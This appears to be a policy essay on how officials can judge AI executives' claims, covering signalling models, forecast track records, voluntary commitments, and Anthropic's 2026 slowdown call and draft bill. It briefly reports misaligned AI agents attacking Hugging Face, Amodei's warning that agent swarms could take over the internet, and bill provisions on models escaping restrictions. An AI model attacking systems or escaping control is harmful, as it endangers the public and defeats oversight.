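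Selective disclosure is harder to notice than silence. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a salesman whose chart shows one furnace with a lower lifetime cost than the others. The chart may be accurate, but the salesman chose which chart to show. When an executive shows an official an impressive safety result, the official should therefore ask which other tests the company ran, and see those results too.

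### Penalties for exaggeration

Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* examines the case between cheap talk and fully checkable evidence, where speakers can lie but have a reason not to. They might face a penalty if caught, have to spend money falsifying evidence, or simply dislike lying.

A simplified version keeps the losses from the cheap-talk model, removes the top and bottom of the scale, and adds a penalty of *k* times the square of the exaggeration. In the simplest stable outcome, the executive exaggerates by *b* ÷ *k*. If *b* is 0.05 and *k* is 0.5, every report is 0.1 too high. The official knows this, so he or she subtracts 0.1 and learns the exact truth.

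The executive gains nothing by exaggerating but has to keep doing it. The official subtracts 0.1 from every report, so an executive who reported the truth would make the danger seem smaller than it is. Heavier penalties reduce the exaggeration, and very light ones make it enormous.

In practice, the scale of possible warnings has a top, because no prediction is worse than human extinction. Speakers who exaggerate therefore run out of stronger claims. In Kartik's model, speakers near the top of the scale send the same highest messages, whatever the penalty for lying, so the listener can't tell them apart. This makes the most extreme warnings the hardest to interpret, even when lying is penalized.

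Penalties also require someone to show that a statement was false. That is feasible for a report about a test or an accident but much harder for a forecast, because an executive whose forecast fails can say it was an honest opinion.

### Several speakers

If one executive's warning should raise an official's estimate of the danger from 20% to 27%, three such warnings should raise it to about 46%, provided that each executive judged the danger independently and their motives for warning without cause didn't overlap. But the heads of frontier developers read the same research, hire from one another and sell similar products. If any motive that led one of them to warn without cause would have led the others to do the same, the second and third warnings add nothing to the first.

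*A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies cheap talk in which an official consults two perfectly informed experts one after the other. The official never gains by consulting both if they lean the same way, but always does if they lean in opposite directions. In the second case, letting the experts rebut each other can bring out the whole truth.

Which way executives lean depends on the question. Altman and Amodei both benefit if officials believe that AI is about to become extremely powerful, so their agreement on that point is weak evidence. Their companies have proposed different rules on whether the government should be able to block a release, and officials could learn more about that question by having each executive respond to the other's argument. Jensen Huang of Nvidia is a useful opponent for Amodei because he leans against restrictions. But both experts in Krishna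 and Morgan's model know all the facts, whereas Huang can't see the results of Anthropic's internal tests, so he can find faults in Amodei's argument but may not notice that a fact is missing.

An official could also make disagreement unpleasant for the speakers. Wolitzky describes a case in which two speakers report on the same fact, and the listener does something both dislike if their reports differ. Each then tells the truth because they expect the other to. An official could apply this by requiring two companies to report separately on an incident that involved both their models, and subjecting both to a long inspection if their accounts differed. This approach fails if the companies can agree on a story beforehand.

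### Statements against interest

People often find a statement more believable when it hurts the speaker. American courts apply a version of this idea to hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. They normally exclude hearsay, but Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception when the speaker can't testify and the statement was so damaging to their finances, or so likely to expose them to a lawsuit or prosecution, that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

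The Supreme Court read the exception narrowly in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a man's rental car. He admitted knowing about it and said he was carrying it for Williamson. The Court held that the exception covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker, not the other statements made with them, because mixing falsehood with a damaging truth is a good way to lie.

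The formal rule doesn't apply to an executive testifying in person, but its reasoning is useful. Journalists often treat an executive's request for regulation as especially credible because it seems to go against the executive's own interest. There are two reasons to doubt this.

A rule that a chief executive supports may burden the company's rivals more than the company itself, so an official has to look at who would bear the cost before deciding whether the statement serves the company's interests or goes against them.

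Asking for a law costs a company far less than obeying one. Suppose a licensing law would cost a company $500 million, and a speech by its chief executive in favour of the law raises the chance of it passing by one percentage point. The expected cost of the speech is $5 million, which the company may recover in goodwill. The speech would be much stronger evidence if the law were one vote short of passing, because the executive would then be risking most of the $500 million.

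An admission of failure usually qualifies better than a proposal does, especially if the company had no duty to make it. An official should still check what the admission was for. Amodei's admission about the fixed requirements in Anthropic's safety policy embarrassed a company that markets itself on safety, but he used it to argue against prescriptive laws. By the logic of *Williamson*, the official can give the admission some credit but still has to judge the argument separately.

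The cheap-talk model offers some support for the courts' idea. Wolitzky explains that in this model, a speaker who wants a high response can credibly "confess" that the true state is the lowest one. An executive who wants strict rules could therefore credibly admit that a danger turned out to be small, while Huang could credibly warn of one.

### Discounting a statement without reversing it

Even if AI companies issue warnings to sell their products, it doesn't follow that AI isn't dangerous. If the executive in the first example would warn 90% of the time whether or not the danger was serious, the warning is not evidence either way, and the official should stay at 20% rather than go lower.

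A warning would lower the official's belief only if the executive were more likely to warn when the danger isn't serious than when it is. If the chance of a warning were 40% when the danger is serious and 60% when it isn't, the official's belief would fall to about 14%. This could happen if a company with a dangerous model kept quiet to avoid lawsuits, while one with a harmless model exaggerated its power. But anyone who believes this about a particular company has to show more than that it profits from warnings.

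Nvidia's interest in selling chips likewise makes Huang's reassurances weak evidence of safety, but not evidence of danger.

Hearing an executive speak can legitimately make a listener more sceptical in one case. If the company could easily have published test results that supported its warning but offered only description, the missing results count against the claim, for the same reason that silence is suspicious.

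### What the models leave out

The cheap-talk model assumes that the official knows the speaker's bias, *b*, exactly. Real officials may not know which way an executive leans, because a frontier developer has motives to lean either way and the balance can change from month to month. An official who doesn't know the direction of the bias can't correct for it by discounting every warning, and one who discounts everyone equally will underrate the speakers who are frank.

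Executives also testify repeatedly, unlike the speaker in the basic model, so they may tell the truth today to be believed next year. This incentive has limits. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025) studied an adviser and a decision-maker who face a new problem each time. The decision-maker can in principle get the best possible result, but cannot get close to it if the two can renegotiate. A government that threatened never to listen to OpenAI again after a false statement would face this difficulty, because carrying out the threat would cut it off from information it needed, and both sides would soon want to start talking again. Concern for reputation can also distort what people say, as when an executive afraid of looking reckless endorses a warning they only half believe.

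A larger gap in Crawford and Sobel's model is that it assumes the speaker knows the truth and decides how much of it to reveal, while executives may be sincerely wrong about AI. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to start AI companies, they hire others who agree, and they may find it easier to believe things that make their work seem important. An executive whose income depends on selling chips could just as honestly come to believe that the danger is small.

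Suppose the official were certain that an executive's warning was sincere, and that executives come to believe a danger is serious in 80% of the cases where it is and in 30% of the cases where it isn't. The official's estimate of the chance that the danger is serious should then rise from 20% to 40%. The 71% in the earlier example depended on the assumption that companies seldom take an expensive step over a danger that turns out not to be serious. If they misjudge dangers as often as this, even a very expensive act can't raise the estimate above 40%, because the act shows only what the company believes. The 80% and 30% are invented, and to replace them with real figures, officials would have to compare executives' past predictions with what happened.

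## How well have the executives' forecasts held up?

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. The Commission later named three AI chief executives among its sources, and dozens of scientists asked her to withdraw the statement. Her deadline is the end of 2026, so there is now enough evidence to judge both her forecast and the scientists' objection.

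### The von der Leyen case

In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* in Paris in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen said that "some expect" AI to approach human reasoning within a year. On 20 May, in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she presented this as the Commission's own view. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we" thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year."

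She was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU had allocated 90% of its existing budget in advance, and she gave AI and natural disasters as examples of things nobody could plan for years ahead.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the claim. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It cited professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named four experts: Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and Yoshua Bengio. Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The ICCL also noticed that the reply contained a link with a ChatGPT address, and complained to the European Ombudsman that officials were using AI to write public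 documents without saying so.

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter from 73 scientists (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). The signatories called von der Leyen's claim "unscientific and inaccurate" and the executives' words "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" in the letter's opening paragraphs, which peberanek reproduces in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025). When they named the Commission's sources, they listed the three executives but not Bengio. They asked von der Leyen to retract the claim, check companies' marketing more carefully and seek impartial evidence. More than 200 academics had signed within a week.

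According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, not predicting human-level AI the next year. That is weaker than what von der Leyen said. The letter quoted her exactly, but MLex's summary strengthened her claim by replacing "approach" with "reach".

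### Was the forecast right?

The forecast that AI would "approach human reasoning" has mostly held up, though the phrase is loose. By late 2026 AI was solving problems that had defeated the best human mathematicians for decades. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in September AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize, although formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths questions with answers that a computer can check, AI scored 94% by September 2026. The best score before OpenAI's o3 model was 2%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

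Von der Leyen would have been wrong if she had said that AI would match people at everything. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) were still forecasting when a company would choose AI researchers over the best human ones, in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Todd sees no large effect of AI on employment or economic output yet.

The signatories were therefore wrong to call the claim inaccurate. They also said that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims*. But some data did support such predictions, because four months before the letter, AI systems had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), which runs large forecasting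 surveys, noted this result at the time.

A system can win a maths contest and still lack everyday judgement, which was a good reason in 2025 to doubt the forecast. But the signatories went further and called it inaccurate seven weeks before the year in question began. They also complained that the executives' statements lacked "formal proof", which nobody can supply for a forecast, including one that AI will progress slowly.

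### Did the Commission have good grounds?

The scientists' complaint about the Commission's sources was much stronger. Three of the four named experts run companies that earn more when people expect AI to become powerful soon. Huang and Amodei disagree about regulation, but both benefit from this expectation because it gives customers a reason to buy Nvidia's chips and Anthropic's models. The three executives' agreement therefore added little evidence beyond any one executive's statement.

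Bengio's opinion was better evidence because he had no such company to promote, and the signatories weakened their case by omitting him. But one scientist is weak support for a sentence that begins "we expect". Von der Leyen also dropped the "some" she had used in her Paris speech, which implied that the Commission had done its own analysis. It took a records request to find out whose forecast it was.

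A more careful procedure might well have given a worse answer, though. The Commission could have consulted *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, which surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023. But researchers as a group expected slow progress. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, whose median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved maths problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. AI seems to have solved such a problem 21 months after the survey.

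That result doesn't justify the Commission's method of taking executives at their word. It should still ask for the evidence behind their forecasts next time.

How carefully a forecast should be checked also depends on how it will be used. Von der Leyen used hers to argue that the EU couldn't foresee its needs, and she could have made the same argument if AI had unexpectedly stalled. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, point to decisions that are harder to undo. They found similar language about progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the Commission's AI Continent plan, and note that the EU wants to triple its data centre capacity in five to seven years. If the forecasts behind such a plan turn out badly wrong, the EU will be left with buildings and electricity contracts it doesn't need.

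### Nine forecasts by executives

Amodei made some of his most specific forecasts in a March 2025 interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* collected others by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) quotes Altman's forecast about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* gives the date of Musk's forecast. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) includes verdicts on several of these forecasts.

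| Who and when | Forecast (the speaker's own words in quotation marks) | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI will be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" and make a real difference to how much companies produce | End of 2025 | Missed on output: AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks, by Todd's figures |
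| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| Amodei, March 2025 | In twelve months, AI may be writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Missed: in June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies" |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
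| Amodei, March 2025 | Models "as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across a whole bunch of fields" in two to four years | March 2029 | Not yet due; well advanced in mathematics |
| Altman, early 2025 | AGI will "probably get developed" during Trump's term | January 2029 | Not yet due |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | AGI is "probably only a few short years away" | No date | Nobody can score it without a date |
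| Amodei, September 2026 | In 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" | September 2027 | Not yet due |

All four of the executives' forecasts that have fallen due were wrong, and each time the executives expected change too soon. The coding forecasts were still fairly close, because by mid-2026 AI was writing most of the code at the companies that build it. An official who in 2025 had believed Amodei's forecast but added a year would have been better prepared for 2026 than one who had dismissed it as sales talk.

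### Vague words, selective memory and small samples

Several of those verdicts are debatable because of how the executives phrased their forecasts. Altman said that agents "may" join the workforce, which is true even if they don't. Amodei spoke of 90% of "the code" without saying whose. He was a long way off if he meant all code written anywhere, but much closer if he meant code at a few AI companies.

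Amodei's September 2026 warning is even harder to score. *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) opens with a summary saying that swarms of agents "could take over the internet as soon as six months from now". But Amodei wrote that he worried a swarm could be *capable* of this if it had greater abilities than the agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July but was as badly misaligned. So a year without a takeover wouldn't prove him wrong. To settle the question, someone would have to test whether the agents of that time could take over a sealed copy of a network.

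Executives can be more precise. Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* lists what "powerful AI" would do: prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels, build difficult software from scratch, and work for days or weeks on one task. An official can check each item, and AI has already proved unsolved theorems. In the March 2025 interview, Amodei said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident in his Nobel forecast. A percentage like that helps officials judge his accuracy only across many forecasts. If he made twenty at 75% confidence, about fifteen should come true, so a single miss would be very weak evidence that he forecasts badly.

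Forecast dates also slip. In January 2025, Amodei's latest date for AI that beats almost everyone at almost everything was the end of 2027. A year later he expected his "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported, and in June 2026 he again gave it another year or two. If the two descriptions mean roughly the same thing, his latest date slipped by about six months over seventeen months. It slipped more slowly than time passed, so it still got closer.

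People also choose which forecasts to remember. AI Forecast Ledger logs "the loudest public predictions about AI", and loud predictions tend to be extreme ones, which fail more often. In the March 2025 interview, Amodei instead recalled successful predictions from about 2019, that AI would soon earn billions of dollars and help people write code, and offered them as a reason to believe his next ones.

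AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and counted one as correct, a success rate of 20%. Five forecasts are too few to support a percentage, because a forecaster with a 50% chance of being right each time would get at most one of five right about 19% of the time. One of the four misses was a prediction about radiologists by Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist rather than an executive. The other three were the forecasts by Musk, Altman and Amodei that came due in 2025. All three depended on how fast AI improved that year, so they are closer to one test than to three.

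### How independent forecasters did

Forecasters outside the companies have also been wrong, mostly in the opposite direction. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the median forecasts in a survey with AI's scores at the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes a forecast of the longest software tasks AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by the time a human expert would need.

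| Question | Independent forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the maths olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Achieved in July 2025 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on simple computer-use tasks, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Score on a cybersecurity test, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Length of software task, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
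| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The forecasters predicted some test scores well a year ahead but did badly on achievements that seemed further off. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That equals a steady chance of about 6% a year, and AI seems to have solved one in roughly the first year. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who expected this kind of progress. Todd recalls that when Schmidt predicted it in July 2025, Gary Marcus, who had testified alongside Altman in 2023, called it "pure fantasy".

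Independent forecasters disagree with one another about AGI more than the executives do. In April and May 2026 the institute asked its panel when most panellists would agree that AGI existed. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening by 2100 and thought the most likely date, if it happened, was around 2050. Superforecasters said 2047.

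In November the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its forecasters had changed their minds quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved one median forecast for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's forecasts barely changed in August. Then METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Even the most aggressive version of the project's August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

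The forecasts of 2050 and 2027 differ partly because they were based on different questions. The panel counted AI as AGI only if it was on sale, affordable and recognised as AGI by a majority of panellists, while the AI Futures Project asked only what AI could do. Most of the panel's answers also came before the summer, when, according to Amodei, AI began advancing drastically faster. But an official who asked for "an independent forecast" in 2026 could have got either answer.

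The AI Futures Project's forecast wasn't fully independent of the companies, either. Its largest influence was METR's report on Anthropic, and two of its other methods used staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work and a graph that Anthropic published. Lifland and colleagues warn that such self-reports may be too optimistic. When their forecast agrees with Amodei's, part of the agreement comes from shared data.

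Todd scored several groups' forecasts over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI most, experts did better, and company leaders were "too optimistic, and only a little". He writes that people would have done pretty well if they had assumed that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen. Todd has some stake in the verdict, because critics had accused him of falling for executives' hype when he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. His rule also comes from a period when AI progress sped up, and it would have worked badly if progress had stalled. Still, the olympiad and revenue figures support his claim that superforecasters were too cautious.

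Governments can now also get forecasts from AI systems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that these systems equal or beat the best human forecasters on standard questions. They also cost far less than a team of superforecasters. Officials most need answers to conditional questions, such as how much a law would reduce a risk if a legislature passed it, but researchers are still working out how well AI systems handle these. General models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only months behind the specialised forecasting systems, but an official who used one for forecasts about AI companies would be relying on an AI company's product.

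## Do the companies act as their chief executives speak?

Executives control whether their companies keep a promise, but not whether a forecast comes true. Since 2023 AI companies have made several voluntary commitments, which are public promises to a government that no law enforces, and researchers have checked two sets of them. A harder test came in autumn 2026, when Amodei called on the industry to slow down and his main rivals agreed. Officials could watch what the companies did next, and a leak let them see what Anthropic had been asking Congress for in private.

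### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing their models for dangers, rewarding outsiders who find flaws, and protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model.

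In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and searched for what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed it had done what the item described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-item pairs and agreed on about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

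| Company | Items with public evidence |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was 53%. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public information with the government. On protecting model weights, 11 companies scored zero and the average was about 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the company scores it describes fit the lower figure.)

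A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because most of the commitments didn't require it to publish anything. A company might guard its model weights well but keep its methods secret so that thieves can't learn them. Some signatories hardly develop models at all, so they had few weights to guard. But the companies also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, which only works if outsiders know about the rewards. Half of the companies scored zero on that commitment, most likely because they weren't offering any.

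The scores can also make a company look better than it is. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse. The White House had asked companies to commit "generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy, and almost any company can claim to have done that.

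Even a high score doesn't show that the promise changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The first seven signatories also did better than later signatories, and the researchers suspect this is because the commitments were closer to how the first seven already worked.

The promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were stricter. Companies agreed to publish a safety framework stating which risks they would treat as intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below an intolerable level. Twenty companies eventually signed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them had still published no framework, including all three Chinese signatories. This is a clear failure,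 because even a company with a private framework would not have kept its promise to publish one.

The other twelve companies published safety frameworks, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded on 65 weighted criteria covering how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The researchers took their standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores were low. They accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. They are more concerned that the wording is often too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitment.

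A company that promises "appropriate safeguards" for a dangerous model can call whatever it did appropriate, but a company that promises not to release any model that passes a named test of bioweapons knowledge can be shown to have broken its promise. The White House was partly to blame for the vague promises of 2023, since it published them in a loose three-page document. The companies wrote the Seoul frameworks themselves, so they are responsible for the vagueness there. That vagueness may reflect honest uncertainty about a new technology, but it also leaves a company free to do as it likes, so officials should give it little credit for such a promise.

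### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He didn't ask anyone to stop, and he wrote that "Progress will still seem fast", so Anthropic could have released a new model that autumn without breaking his word.

He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, and that companies and democratic governments govern the pace of AI together. He also wanted the United States to seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access, whatever its rivals did.

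Many people inside the companies already held similar views. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. *Pacing the Frontier* says that competition puts each company under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Another signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing these tools before the government got involved.

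Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed Amodei within hours of his call to slow AI development. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported the first two endorsements that day. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) quotes Altman as calling the evaluators "a great idea" and adding, "and we will do the same". Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right." Altman's post is more useful to an official because it contains a checkable promise.

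David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, replied that the companies were free to slow down on their own. That's a fair challenge, but competition gives even a sincere company a reason to refuse, at least when slowing down would put it far behind its rivals. Altman himself weakened that defence three days after the essay, at the Dreamforce technology conference, where he appeared with Amodei and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026) reports that he called it dangerous for companies to imply that they would slow down only if their rivals did. Huang called the choice between speed and safety a false one. He said a company that is unsure about a model should fix it, but the industry as a whole should move as fast as it can. Whichever of them is right, officials can reasonably judge a company by what it does alone.

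They also have a particular reason to do so with Anthropic. Karpf pointed out that the company was winning the race when Amodei wrote, and had just had two profitable quarters in a row. If every company slowed equally, the leader would stay ahead, so a joint slowdown would hurt Anthropic less than it would hurt a company trying to catch up. By the same reasoning, Altman had more to lose than Amodei by agreeing, though he risked very little by writing a post.

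### What they did next

| | Steps towards restraint | Business as usual |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Let in outside evaluators; set a 14-day wait before a new model can help improve the next one; delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | Sold shares to the public; released new models |
| OpenAI | Agreed terms with outside evaluators; delayed its sale of shares; scrapped a model | Released new models |

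Both companies acted on the most specific promise made in September. In October Anthropic gave six people from METR access like that of its own staff (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, each working within an agreed scope. That scope could turn out narrower than the access Altman had promised, but two months is quick compared with the record of the eight Seoul signatories that had published nothing in a year and a half. It probably helped that the promise was precise, because a failure to keep it would have been easy to notice.

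The White House also became more receptive. Trump called the whole idea a "sick conspiracy" two days after the essay, but on 29 September the White House held a meeting with AI companies. By November, Amodei was writing that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated similar steps across the industry. This change would have been unwelcome to a company that had made the call only because it expected the government to refuse.

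Karpf had criticised Amodei for not being worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Anthropic went ahead on 19 November, selling shares at $83 each and raising about $81 billion. OpenAI delayed its own sale, so by Karpf's test it seems the more worried company. But companies also delay share sales because they expect a poor price, and they scrap models that perform badly or cost too much to run. OpenAI's two decisions are evidence of restraint only if it would have gone ahead with both the sale and the model had it not been worried. An official could ask how the scrapped model scored on safety tests and whether OpenAI decided to drop it before or after seeing the results.

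Amodei's essay asked companies to improve their models more slowly, not to raise less money, so Anthropic's share sale doesn't contradict it either. But the sale makes his request harder to carry out, because the company now has more money for computing power and new shareholders who invested expecting growth.

On 30 November Amodei proposed a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days for itself, roughly a sixth to a quarter of what Amodei proposed for everyone. This is weak evidence about the company's sincerity, because a sincere company in a race might well choose a short wait, and an insincere one would too.

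The delay in training is better evidence. Anthropic postponed the main stage of training for its next model by six weeks, from November to January, which is a substantial delay in an industry that releases new models every few months. Outside evaluators with an employee's access should be able to tell whether the training run has started, and whether the company postponed it for safety or because the chips arrived late.

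Investors don't seem to have expected these steps to do Anthropic much harm. Parekh notes that its shares had dipped below $83 the week before and rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but if a safety measure raises a company's share price, even a company that didn't care about safety would have a reason to adopt it. Anthropic also announced the measures eleven days after its share sale. Announcing them before the sale, when buyers could still have offered less, would have been a more convincing signal.

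Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead many times for the sake of its mission. Officials can check this by asking for dates and figures.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The company confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). A spokesperson said the bill represented proposals Anthropic had been advocating since June, when Amodei publicly called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

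| | Amodei's essay, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October |
|---|---|---|
| Who stops a model | The government, in light of an outside assessment | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Dangers that count | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research | The first three |
| Who tests | A federal agency, or private testers that the government authorises and inspects | Private evaluators that register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
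| State laws | No request to override them | Overrides state laws on frontier AI safety, but not on matters such as child safety |

Under the draft, an evaluator would periodically examine a developer and its models. The developer could pay the evaluator, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The department would then have to persuade a federal court in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

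The word "imminent" could matter more than the numbers. Suppose evaluators saw a 5% chance that, within two years, a model would help someone make a weapon that killed 10,000 people. The expected toll would be 500 deaths, ten times the threshold. A judge could still refuse to block the model, because a 5% chance over two years is hard to call imminent. 陈 notes that no AI safety incident disclosed so far would have met all the conditions.

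The judge would also decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) reports an objection from Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm the public might suffer if the model stayed on sale. Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model, because it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending one over catastrophic risks.

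Congress already had a stricter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. It also requires outside evaluators and would override largely the same state laws, but it sets standards for evaluators and requires them to be licensed. Anthropic's draft does neither, and would not let the Commerce Department set such standards later. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicts that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." This is plausible because the developer chooses and pays the evaluator.

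The draft is stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some places. Hashim, who is otherwise very critical of it, credits it with good rules on how companies secure their systems, and with ways of dealing with automated AI research and models that escape their restrictions. Automated research still wouldn't be a ground for blocking a model. The draft would also require developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days.

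陈 suspects that the bill would keep newcomers out by making entry very expensive. That charge is weaker, because a start-up would not face the expense until it had become very large. Anthropic's June framework, on which the company based the bill, would cover only companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. By 陈's own count, only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI qualify.

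#### Anthropic's reply

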